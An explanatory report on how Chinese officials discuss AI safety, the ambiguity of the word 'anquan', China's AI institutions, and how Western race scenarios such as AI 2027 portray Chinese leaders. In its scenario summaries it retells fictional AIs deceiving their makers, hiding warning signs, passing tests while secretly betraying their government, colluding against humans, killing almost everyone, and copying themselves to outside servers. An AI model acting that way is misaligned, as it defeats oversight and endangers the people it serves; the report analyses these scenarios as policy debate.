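# Chinese official statements on AI safety and the claim that China is reckless about AI risk

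## Who speaks for China on AI, and what their words for safety mean

The United States and China are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence. Chinese officials, regulators and scholars have written a good deal about the dangers of AI, but Western writers who imagine a race between the two countries towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, often assume that China's leaders discount the chance of catastrophe. In 2026 researchers at the American company Anthropic warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks.

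Outsiders find Chinese statements on AI safety hard to assess. A decision by the ruling party's leadership and a professor's newspaper column may contain nearly the same sentence about AI risk, but only the decision obliges officials to act. Many of the texts also use *anquan* (安全), a Chinese word that means both "safety" and "security".

### Terms for AI risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or lasting, society-wide harm. People could cause such harm by misusing AI, for instance to help build a biological weapon, or an AI system could cause it by acting outside human control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It can lead to loss of control, because a system with unintended goals may resist correction. However, a misaligned system is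 still under control if its operators can switch it off.

Chinese drafters sometimes use "loss of control" loosely. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, quote an official Chinese framework on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The worry there is misuse by terrorists who learn about these weapons from AI systems. The same framework also covers loss of human control over AI systems, so readers can learn little from counting how often the phrase appears.

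A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers release many open-weight models and, according to The Straits Times, argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them for defence. Criminals can also adapt them for attack, and a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

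### The institutions

The Chinese Communist Party governs through state bodies that it controls. Xi Jinping heads the Party as general secretary. Below him are the Politburo Standing Committee, which consists of a handful of top leaders, and the much larger Central Committee, which meets in sessions called plenums. Party commissions set direction in particular fields. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump, Sheehan writes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organisations. Lower-level ministries and agencies write almost all of the AI regulations.

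The State Council is China's cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang. It issued the two major national plans for developing AI, in 2017 and 2025.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content and generative AI. It is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Most of the agency's work on AI has concerned what people can see online. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes a campaign in which cyberspace authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts for offences such as AI-made rumours and impersonation. Over roughly the past two years, however, Sheehan has seen the CAC and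 its subordinate bodies take up other dangers, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. One of those bodies is TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity standards.

Three economic and technical ministries matter as well:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and oversees computing infrastructure and data policy. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently also asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries. Nobody announced this role, and Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works.
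- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) leads on industrial uses of AI. It co-signs the CAC's regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds major research projects. Since 2023 it has also served as the office of the Party's science commission, which makes it an adviser to the top leadership on where the technology is heading.

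The Ministry of State Security runs China's intelligence service and secret police. It takes part in testing for software vulnerabilities, and its minister, Chen Yixin, writes publicly about AI as a threat to the state. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI, and its arms control department coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

Foreigners therefore hear most from the Foreign Ministry, which has little say over AI at home. The Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC or the military. So a diplomat's promise about AI safety is weak evidence of what Chinese regulators will demand of a Chinese company. The Asia Society also finds that no Chinese body has both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results, and it describes a similar gap in Washington.

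### Kinds of document and their authority

A document's political authority in China can differ from its legal force. A Central Committee decision outranks a statute politically because the legislature follows the Party's direction, but a court cannot fine a company for breaching the decision. The table gives a rough order of authority.

| Document | Whom it binds | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | Party members and, through them, state bodies; creates no legal duty for companies | Domestic |
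| Leader's speech, or the official summary of one | Officials, as political direction | Domestic, except for speeches at international meetings |
| Law passed by the national legislature | Everyone within its scope | Domestic |
| Department rule | The companies and people that the department regulates | Domestic |
| Recommended standard | Nobody directly, though regulators may use it as a test | Domestic developers |
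| Governance framework | Nobody | Mainly domestic, with a foreign readership in view |
| Signed essay by an official | Nobody | Domestic: officials and readers of Party and government journals |
| State media comment | Nobody | Domestic or foreign, depending on the outlet |
| Scholar's opinion | Nobody | Domestic experts and officials, sometimes foreign colleagues |

The legal texts in this order have a formal ranking. China Justice Observer's *What's Chinese Legal System?* (2020) places the constitution first, then laws, then the State Council's administrative regulations, with department rules and local legislation at the bottom. The Library of Congress (2014) warns researchers that a text called "measures" or "provisions" may be either a State Council regulation or a department rule, and that the issuing body shows which. It may also be neither, because ministries also issue "normative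 documents," which fell outside the Legislation Law of 2000.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, are a department rule. Most binding Chinese rules on AI have been department rules, each covering a particular technology or use, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The CAC signed the Interim Measures first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other bodies. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the order of signatures as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, and reads the NDRC's place as a sign that economic growth had become a higher priority relative to control.

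Recommended standards are less voluntary than their name suggests. A developer must file a generative AI model with the CAC before launching it to the Chinese public, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) notes that the model must meet the agency's standards to pass. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the main standard for generative AI as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. In a note to the translation, however, the translators doubted that regulators could enforce the standard's stricter measures on companies that compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

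TC260 first published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has updated it since, but the framework does not bind companies. Sheehan and Singer studied the 2025 version and concluded that it is meant mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, which makes it better evidence of official thinking than a text written for diplomats would be. TC260 released it during China's own Cybersecurity Week rather than waiting a few days for the United Nations General Assembly, and the earlier version had led within four months to a draft plan for new technical standards. The intended audience is open to dispute, however, because Sheehan and Singer also found some signs of a foreign one. TC260 issued an official English translation and presented the original framework as a way of carrying out a Chinese diplomatic initiative.

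In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, set out six major risks from AI in a signed essay in the CAC's journal. The essay has no legal effect. Like other signed essays, it gets nearly all its weight from who signed it, and few officials would ignore Chen. Reports for readers abroad emphasized different parts of it. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, led with his call for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, led with the two American models that Chen had named as a cybersecurity concern, and reported that the first risk on his list was the threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security".

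State media outlets also write for different readers. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes in Chinese and English. *Guangming Daily* belongs to the Party's Central Committee but addresses academics, teachers and other intellectuals, as the translator David Cowhig explains in his introduction to one of its articles on AI, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (Cowhig 2026). A professor wrote the article, and the Party's ideological journal *Qiushi* reprinted it. Such reprinting suggests that editors found the argument acceptable, but it does not make the argument policy.

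What Chinese scholars say about AI is not binding, and specialists disagree about how much it matters. Research for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced the concepts in China's AI regulations back to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. The 2023 rules on generative AI are the strongest evidence of scholars' influence. The CAC's draft would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which was practically impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published objections, companies lobbied more quietly, and the final text was less strict on many points. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, academics have kept debating intensely since then, but a more cautious government seems to take up little of what they say. Two groups of Chinese scholars have also drafted complete AI laws.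 Neither draft has legal standing, but a Western reader who finds one in translation can easily mistake it for a government bill.

### *Anquan*: safety or security

At its July 2024 meeting, known as the Third Plenum, the Central Committee called for a system to oversee *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), literally "artificial intelligence *anquan*". Singer and Sheehan translate this as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", and the newsletter AI Safety in China also uses "safety". To an English-speaking AI researcher, that wording suggests officials checking whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its developers' control.

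If the word is translated as "security" instead of "safety", the sentence becomes a call to supervise AI security. That suggests protecting the state and its networks against hackers, data leaks, foreign intelligence services and subversive content, much of which the CAC was already doing. The Chinese wording allows either translation. A Western analyst who considers only "safety" may credit China's leaders with a commitment about catastrophic risk that they did not clearly make, and one who insists on "security" may overlook such a commitment when they do make it.

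The ambiguity occurs throughout the official vocabulary. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that *anquan* also forms part of the Chinese for "national security" and "cybersecurity", and that balancing development against *anquan* is one of Xi's core messages. Translators write "security" in that slogan, but elsewhere they have to decide each time, as CSET says in a note to its translation of one of the scholars' draft laws. The title of the main standard for generative AI contains the word twice, and CSET translates it first as "security", in "Cybersecurity Technology", and then as "safety", in "Basic Safety Requirements". Singer and Sheehan call an earlier draft the "Basic Security Requirements".

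Alex Colville, a researcher at China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, thinks the more reassuring translation of *anquan* has misled Western analysts. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the official English version translated as "AI safety and security". Some Western analysts took the pledge as a sign that the two countries' developers agreed about catastrophic risk. Colville compared it with the generative AI standard, which ten of the 17 signatories had helped to write. The standard lists 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of the Party's "core socialist values". Colville infers that the pledge also puts political security first, meaning the security of Communist Party rule and the political system.

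The comparison shows what the signatories knew the word could cover, but it is weaker evidence of what they meant by it in a different document. Usage has also been changing. Singer and Sheehan agree that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022, but they find that a growing number of senior academics close to the government have since used it for catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The older meaning is still in use alongside the newer one.

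The risks an author lists under *anquan* are usually a better guide to what the term means than the word itself. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun to build a "safety" benchmark for AI models. The main concerns in the newspaper's summary were data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact. Both are real product faults, but a model without them could still pose a catastrophic risk.

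## How Western race scenarios depict Chinese leaders' view of AI risk

Forecasters, companies and think tanks have published several scenarios, or detailed stories about how the future might go, in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), one of the most widely discussed, describes a race that ends either in human extinction or in American dominance. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over concerns about safety. He and his colleagues admit that much of the story is guesswork, and they present it as a forecast, not a recommendation.

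Two fictional companies lead the race, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, whose name echoes those of two real companies, DeepSeek and Tencent. Both use AI to speed up AI research, so each generation of models helps build the next. In late 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, depending on what an American committee does about a model that may be deceiving its makers.

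### China's position before the split

In the scenario, China starts late. The General Secretary has long favoured manufacturing and distrusted software companies. In the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", hawks in the Party warn him that China can no longer ignore the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He begins to nationalize Chinese AI research. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent, and the government creates a Centralized Development Zone for them at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

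Their main handicap is a shortage of computing power, caused largely by American controls on chip exports. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 and 10% in August 2027, when OpenBrain alone has 20% and all American companies together have 70%. The zone holds 60% of the Chinese share, or about 6% of the world total. A summary by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, instead puts the zone's own share at 10% of the world total.

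In February 2027, Chinese intelligence makes up some of the difference by stealing the weights, or trained parameters, of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model at the time. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because the zone has cut its outside connections. DeepCent, which was six months behind in mid-2026, is two months behind by August 2027.

The August 2027 chapter of AI 2027 describes Chinese leaders' thinking most directly. A spy inside OpenBrain has told China what the newest American model can do and what the company plans next. Chinese leaders conclude that AI is now accelerating its own development and that a small lead could soon decide a war. They also expect to fall further behind, since AI makes DeepCent's research ten times faster and OpenBrain's 25 times faster. Hawks urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made, while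 doves would rather try to steal another model. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that because China fears losing, it has "a natural interest in an arms control treaty", but its approaches to American diplomats lead nowhere.

In the same chapter, a small group of American officials plans for an AI that "goes rogue", which their colleagues think unlikely. *AI 2027* does not say whether anyone in Beijing is doing the same, and no Chinese regulator or safety institute appears in the story. China first takes a public position on the danger in October, when it joins European leaders in demanding a pause after a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect its newest system, Agent-4, of working against them. Meanwhile, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots help turn Americans against AI.

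### The two endings

In the race ending, the American committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs without changing the model's goals. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China is desperate for both sides to slow down. The General Secretary understands that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government. Chinese safety advocates have also argued to him that AI is misaligned, which leaves him "genuinely scared". He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop when it is winning, and the race goes on. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, later make a secret agreement against the humans. In 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

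The slowdown ending begins with the opposite vote, also six to four. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds its AI so that people can follow its reasoning. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result. China still wants a mutual slowdown because the US government has given OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals. Chinese leaders consider going to war if they cannot get a slowdown. Diplomats on both sides discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They reach no agreement because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the other to keep its word.

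DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem. It cannot slow down without falling behind, so it looks for a quick safety method that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts claim to have one. The Party "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders DeepCent to adopt a method that everyone in the room finds plausible. DeepCent has even less expertise in alignment, the work of making AI pursue its makers' goals, than OpenBrain had the previous August.

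The method fails, but by June 2028 a new model, DeepCent-2, is advising the Chinese government and has won its trust. American diplomats warn that the model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run tests designed by the American AI, but they have older Chinese models build and run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. It then secretly betrays China to the American AI in exchange for resources in space. Chinese leaders approve a peace treaty without knowing about this deal, and in 2030 the AIs help to overthrow them.

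### What the text states and what readers infer

In both endings of this story, people at the top of the Chinese project come to fear misalignment. In the slowdown ending, they then persuade themselves that they have solved it, as the American committee does in the race ending. Readers could easily overlook this fear and conclude that China's leaders do not take the danger seriously.

The Americans ignore other warnings too. OpenBrain's safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 before the committee votes. In the slowdown ending, the President rejects a compromise with China in February 2028 and chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose". Two months later some people beg for more time to check whether the AI is safe, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. The AI Futures Project says one of the scenario's main lessons is that China's closeness in the race leads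 the United States to proceed despite signs of misalignment.

AI 2027 treats the two countries differently. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while the American one is misaligned in only one. China never slows down on its own or solves a safety problem that the Americans have missed. Part of the difference comes from computing power, since OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent by the end of 2027 and can slow down with less risk of falling behind. The rest comes from DeepCent's lack of alignment expertise, which AI 2027 asserts without argument.

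The treaty offers are also hard to interpret, even within the story. A country that is losing a race gains from a pause whatever it thinks about AI risk, and the General Secretary wants one both because China is behind and because he worries about misalignment. Real proposals from Beijing are hard to interpret for the same reason as long as Chinese developers trail American ones.

Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, sets out some of his own views in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He compares superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons, which would have let their owner win every conflict. If China knew that America would get there three months earlier, he writes, it might consider giving up or doing something drastic, such as attacking American data centres. In the best case, the two countries would make a deal. This argument does not depend on China being careless,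 since a careful government that expected to lose everything might act the same way. Alexander also expects hacking to be the first AI capability that frightens people, and thinks fear of Chinese hacking AIs will make it harder to argue in America for a pause.

### How readers received *AI 2027*

JD Vance, the US Vice President, said in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would carry on and Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

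Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from that answer. One online critic called the scenario a failure as a safety warning, because most of its plot concerns a Chinese rival and people had read it as a story about competition with China. The critic also complained that only the American AI turns out well, which makes safety and American victory look like the same goal. Others replied that American officials had talked about beating China for years before the scenario appeared, and that a vice president's willingness to even consider a pause was a sign of success. Vance's answer does show that the rivalry with China stayed with him. He asked whether China would stop, although in the race ending China offers to stop and an American president refuses.

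Chinese coverage left out some or all of the material about China. Within a day of AI 2027's publication, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan posted an article about a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligence takes over the world. The business site Sina Finance and the news site The Paper republished it. Its timeline did not mention China, omitting the section "China Wakes Up" and the theft of Agent-2. A writer on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up, joked that the country had already done so ahead of schedule, and dropped the rest of the geopolitics. A user of the video site Bilibili posted a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that stopped before the sections on misalignment and the race with China.

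Smaller outlets discussed the scenario more freely. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, labelled it science fiction and then described the model theft, Taiwan and both endings, but the post had only 24 views two weeks later. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views. Many users objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist, some suspected that the scenario was meant to influence American policy, and others discussed how hard alignment would be.

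The scenario's own website remained accessible in China, so the writers who omitted parts of the scenario were probably censoring themselves. The two mainstream sites published a story about AI destroying humanity but left out the espionage and the rivalry, which suggests their editors considered the politics more sensitive than the danger. Their choice is weak evidence about what China's leaders believe.

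### Other scenarios

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had already portrayed China mainly as a rival and a thief. He predicted that the Communist Party would make an enormous effort to compete once it understood what superintelligence meant, and he urged American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He wanted a secure American lead partly because it would leave time for safety work. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to his chapter on security when they describe the spies inside OpenBrain.

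Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues for a large American lead. In the first of its two scenarios, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the controls have stayed loose and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government adopts AI faster than its rivals, and its hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure.

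Anthropic fears what China's leaders would do with AI that worked as intended, above all automated repression and military use. It does not say what they think about loss of control, and its fears would apply even if Beijing were extremely careful about catastrophic risk. Separately, it argues that close competition would push developers in both countries to release models without proper precautions. It acknowledges that more researchers in China's laboratories and policy circles now worry about AI risk, but argues that their practices still lag behind American ones. It says that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these developers and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, so its comparison needs checking against other evidence.

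Anthropic's account, published in May 2026, also allows an early test of "China Wakes Up", in which the General Secretary starts to nationalize AI research at about that time. Anthropic reports that American models are at least several months ahead, which is similar to the gap in the story. But Chinese AI is organized quite differently than in the story. Alibaba and ByteDance remain separate companies, and according to press reports that Anthropic cites, they train their main models on American chips in South-East Asia. The government is putting much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy.

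China's behaviour varies much more across the five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In "Big AI", Chinese companies fall more than a year behind, and Beijing spends heavily on chips and AI but stops short of an all-out arms race because AI is not yet decisive in war. In one ending of "Plateau", where progress stalls for a time, the United States, the European Union and China respond to a wave of AI-assisted cybercrime by passing matching laws against publishing the weights of very large models.

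"Diplomacy", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, gives China its most cooperative role. An American model copies itself to outside servers in 2027 and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. Just over a year later, an American company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe and asks both governments to halt development above a certain level. The two presidents talk over a hotline set up after the first incident. Neither will stop research at home, but both agree to keep more capable models from the public, secure their data centres and ban the largest open-source models. In one ending, China signs a treaty in 2031 that requires companies to obtain licences and accept inspections. In the other, trust breaks down and safety becomes a new source of conflict between the great powers. Both endings start with the same Chinese leaders, so the outcome depends on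 how events unfold and how far the two sides trust each other.

### Five parts of the recklessness claim

People who call China reckless about AI may mean any of several things. The recklessness claim, that China's leaders and developers take less care over catastrophic AI risk than the danger warrants or than their American rivals do, divides into five parts:

1. China's leaders do not see catastrophic risk. Their speeches and the Party's decisions are the main evidence.
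2. They see it but rank it below development. The best test is what they do when a safety measure would slow growth or weaken China against the United States.
3. China lacks rules and bodies that could act on the risk. This depends on what the law requires, and on whether anyone has both the skill to test a frontier model and the power to stop its release.
4. Chinese developers take less care than American ones. Published evaluations, safeguards and research budgets bear on this, and each needs an American figure beside it.
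5. China's leaders would refuse to slow down or make a deal. Diplomatic proposals count as evidence here, but so does willingness to accept inspection.

Some parts can be true when others are false. A government may be alarmed about AI and still have no one who can test it, and companies may be careless in a country whose leaders are worried. Leaders who do not see a risk cannot be weighing it against growth, so the first two parts are competing explanations of the same behaviour. The table shows how much four of the scenarios rely on each part. The first two columns cover the endings of *AI 2027*, and the third covers Anthropic's scenario of close competition.

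| Part of the claim | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Close competition in 2028 | "Diplomacy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders do not see the risk | Contradicted by November 2027 | Contradicted at first; leaders later trust a misaligned AI | Not needed | Contradicted |
| They rank it below development | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Partly true of both countries |
| They lack rules and bodies | Not needed | Would help explain the failed safety method | Not needed | China must be able to enforce limits |
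| Developers take less care | Not needed | Needed | Asserted | Not needed |
| Leaders would refuse a deal | Contradicted | Mostly contradicted | Cooperation likelier with a large US lead | Contradicted, except for a full halt |

The slowdown ending depends most on Chinese recklessness, but even there China's leaders care about safety and simply rank it below keeping up with the United States. None of the four scenarios requires leaders who never notice the danger or who would reject every deal. Evidence for Vance's worry that China would carry on through an American pause must therefore come from what China has actually said and done, including Beijing's replies to calls for a slowdown.

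Calling Chinese developers reckless can mean that they take too little care given the danger, or that they take less care than their rivals. If developers in both countries take too little care, Chinese developers can be reckless in the first sense without being worse than their rivals. The race ending describes that situation, since both countries build misaligned AI and neither stops in time.

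## What Chinese leaders have said about catastrophic AI risk

The first part of the recklessness claim is that China's leaders do not see a catastrophic risk from AI. They have spoken publicly about the dangers of AI many times since 2023, but it is less clear which dangers they mean. Their most authoritative statement is half a sentence in a July 2024 Party decision, and analysts have interpreted it very differently.

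### The Third Plenum Decision

The Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and issued a Decision. It is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures to complete by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The measure on AI is twelve characters long (建立人工智能安全监管制度). In the official English version of the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央關於進一步全面深化改革* (2024), the Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

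These words end article 51, on public security, in the part of the Decision about national security. The article first covers emergency command and disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biological hazards and cybersecurity, and then AI. *Anquan* appears throughout, and the translators used "safety" for food, "security" for the public, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for a single Chinese term about biology.

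In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) inferred from this placement that the Central Committee was thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that the sentence was not about politically sensitive content from generative AI, because the Decision covers that elsewhere.

The Party teaches such documents to its officials through study books, such as the one CSIS partially translated as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance*, which came from publishing houses under the Party's propaganda and personnel departments. The official commentaries that Sheehan examined differed in which AI risks they raised. An explainer issued with the Decision mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but no danger specific to the most advanced models. An opinion article in the *People's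 Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to Western concerns, calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable. Sheehan concluded that the leadership intended to act but had not made clear which risks it would address.

The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) went further, calling the plenum Xi's "clearest signal yet that he takes the doomers' concerns seriously". Doomers are people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. The magazine noted that the Decision mentioned AI alongside biohazards and natural disasters, and interpreted "AI safety" as AI's potential to endanger humans. It also reported that in June Xi had written to Andrew Yao, China's most respected computer scientist and a prominent voice on AI risk, to praise his work. The passage has since entered American debates. The Machine Intelligence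 Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, reprinted it in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that China wants to cooperate.

The sentence can also be read as routine. Every government inspects food, medicines and factories, and the Central Committee may simply have added AI to the list. It named no hazard and gave the subject half a sentence in 50 pages. Zhang and Li (2025), who work at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presented the planned system in *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles and release new sources of economic growth. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) described the whole plenum as Xi's attempt to speed up technology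 because he was frustrated with slow innovation. The Economist itself found the government divided. The industry ministry wanted researchers to test models for threats to humans, but most security officials thought that falling behind America was the greater risk.

Later documents fit Sheehan's reading best. In February 2025 the government replaced its 2005 emergency response plan with one that requires officials to monitor AI safety risks, along with animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led a Politburo session that again put AI under public security, beside disasters and food safety. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports both events and describes a December 2024 essay from a think tank with close ties to China's security authorities. Its author expected AI safety to be a "key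 area of work for the next five years" because of the Decision, and wanted to keep AI from helping anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The essay does not explicitly mention loss of control, but it does count developing AI more slowly than other countries as a national security risk.

At least some security specialists read the Decision as covering catastrophic misuse. The case that it also covers loss of control is much weaker, because it rests mainly on how readers abroad understand "AI safety".

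### Statements from 2023 to 2025

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, talked about losing control of AI a year before the plenum, at a Security Council briefing on 18 July 2023. In the main passage, which MIRI reproduces, he urged governments to "prevent this technology from turning into a runaway wild horse" and to "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". He said people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted to rule out "autonomous machine killing", a reference to weapons.

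Zhang clearly named loss of control as a risk in his speech, but he was speaking to foreign diplomats and represented a ministry with little say over AI in China.

Xi used similar but milder language that October, when he introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short set of principles for other countries to adopt. One was to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan found nearly the same words in ethical norms that an advisory committee of experts at the science ministry had issued two years earlier, in September 2021. In November 2024, Xi applied the principle to nuclear weapons when he and President Biden agreed that AI should not control them.

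Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He was executive vice premier, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and the head of the Party's science commission, so he far outranked Zhang. Ding told foreign politicians and executives that "reckless competition among countries" over AI would lead to a "gray rhino", a Chinese political term for a danger that is highly probable but neglected. He promised that China would not join in such competition. He said AI could turn out to be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" or a "Pandora's Box", and compared safety measures to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot "step on the accelerator with confidence".

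These remarks mention neither loss of control nor misuse. Ding warned of a race between governments but did not say what the AI would do at the end of it. Concordia AI still regarded the speech as a sign of growing concern. Senior officials seldom call anything a gray rhino, and when they used the term about finance, government action tended to follow. However, China was behind and faced export controls, so it stood to gain from less racing whether or not its leaders were worried about AI risk. The brake metaphor also presents safety as a condition for going fast.

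Three months later Xi addressed the Politburo at a study session on AI. Experts brief the top leaders at these sessions, which Xi also uses to tell the rest of the bureaucracy what he wants. Outsiders see only Xinhua's published summary. According to it, Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines.

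Several specialists discussed the summary in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgment yet of AI safety concerns and expected regulation to follow soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that safety had received a whole paragraph when it usually gets a sentence or two in such documents. They also noted that Xi mentioned no specific technology or scenario. They thought he was putting more emphasis on existing priorities without changing them.

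Helen Toner of CSET was more struck by how little had changed. The summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or AGI, and the expert who briefed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were no longer the fastest-advancing fields. This bears on the first part of the claim, because a leadership worried about losing control of very advanced AI would presumably want to hear from someone who worked on such systems. However, one published summary is weak evidence of what the Politburo discusses.

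The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless saw the session as a hint that the scientists behind CnAISDA, the safety association launched two months earlier, were influencing China's top leaders.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi's most explicit statement came on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. The second of the four main points in his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), was about risk. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Towards the end he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

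Xi thus named both misuse and loss of control. The line about human control attracted the most attention. The Straits Times quoted it as a call for AI to "always remain under human control", which is closer to the English of the 2023 initiative. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, considered the line about loss of control newer and more interesting. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she wrote that this was Xi's first known use of "loss of control" (失控) about AI specifically. He had raised the subject at another Politburo session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general.

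The Chinese text, Xi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), differs from the official English in two places that bear on how seriously he takes the danger. The English describes AI as "advancing at a staggering speed" and then says that safeguards must improve. The Chinese says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. The Chinese wording is stronger on safeguards, but it takes rapid progress for granted and does not suggest slowing down.

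The second difference, unlike the first, makes China sound more focused on safety in English than in Chinese. In the English version, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while in the Chinese it gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (safety and security), a formula familiar to Chinese officials. Xi then compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Zhang had earlier used the image of a bolting horse.

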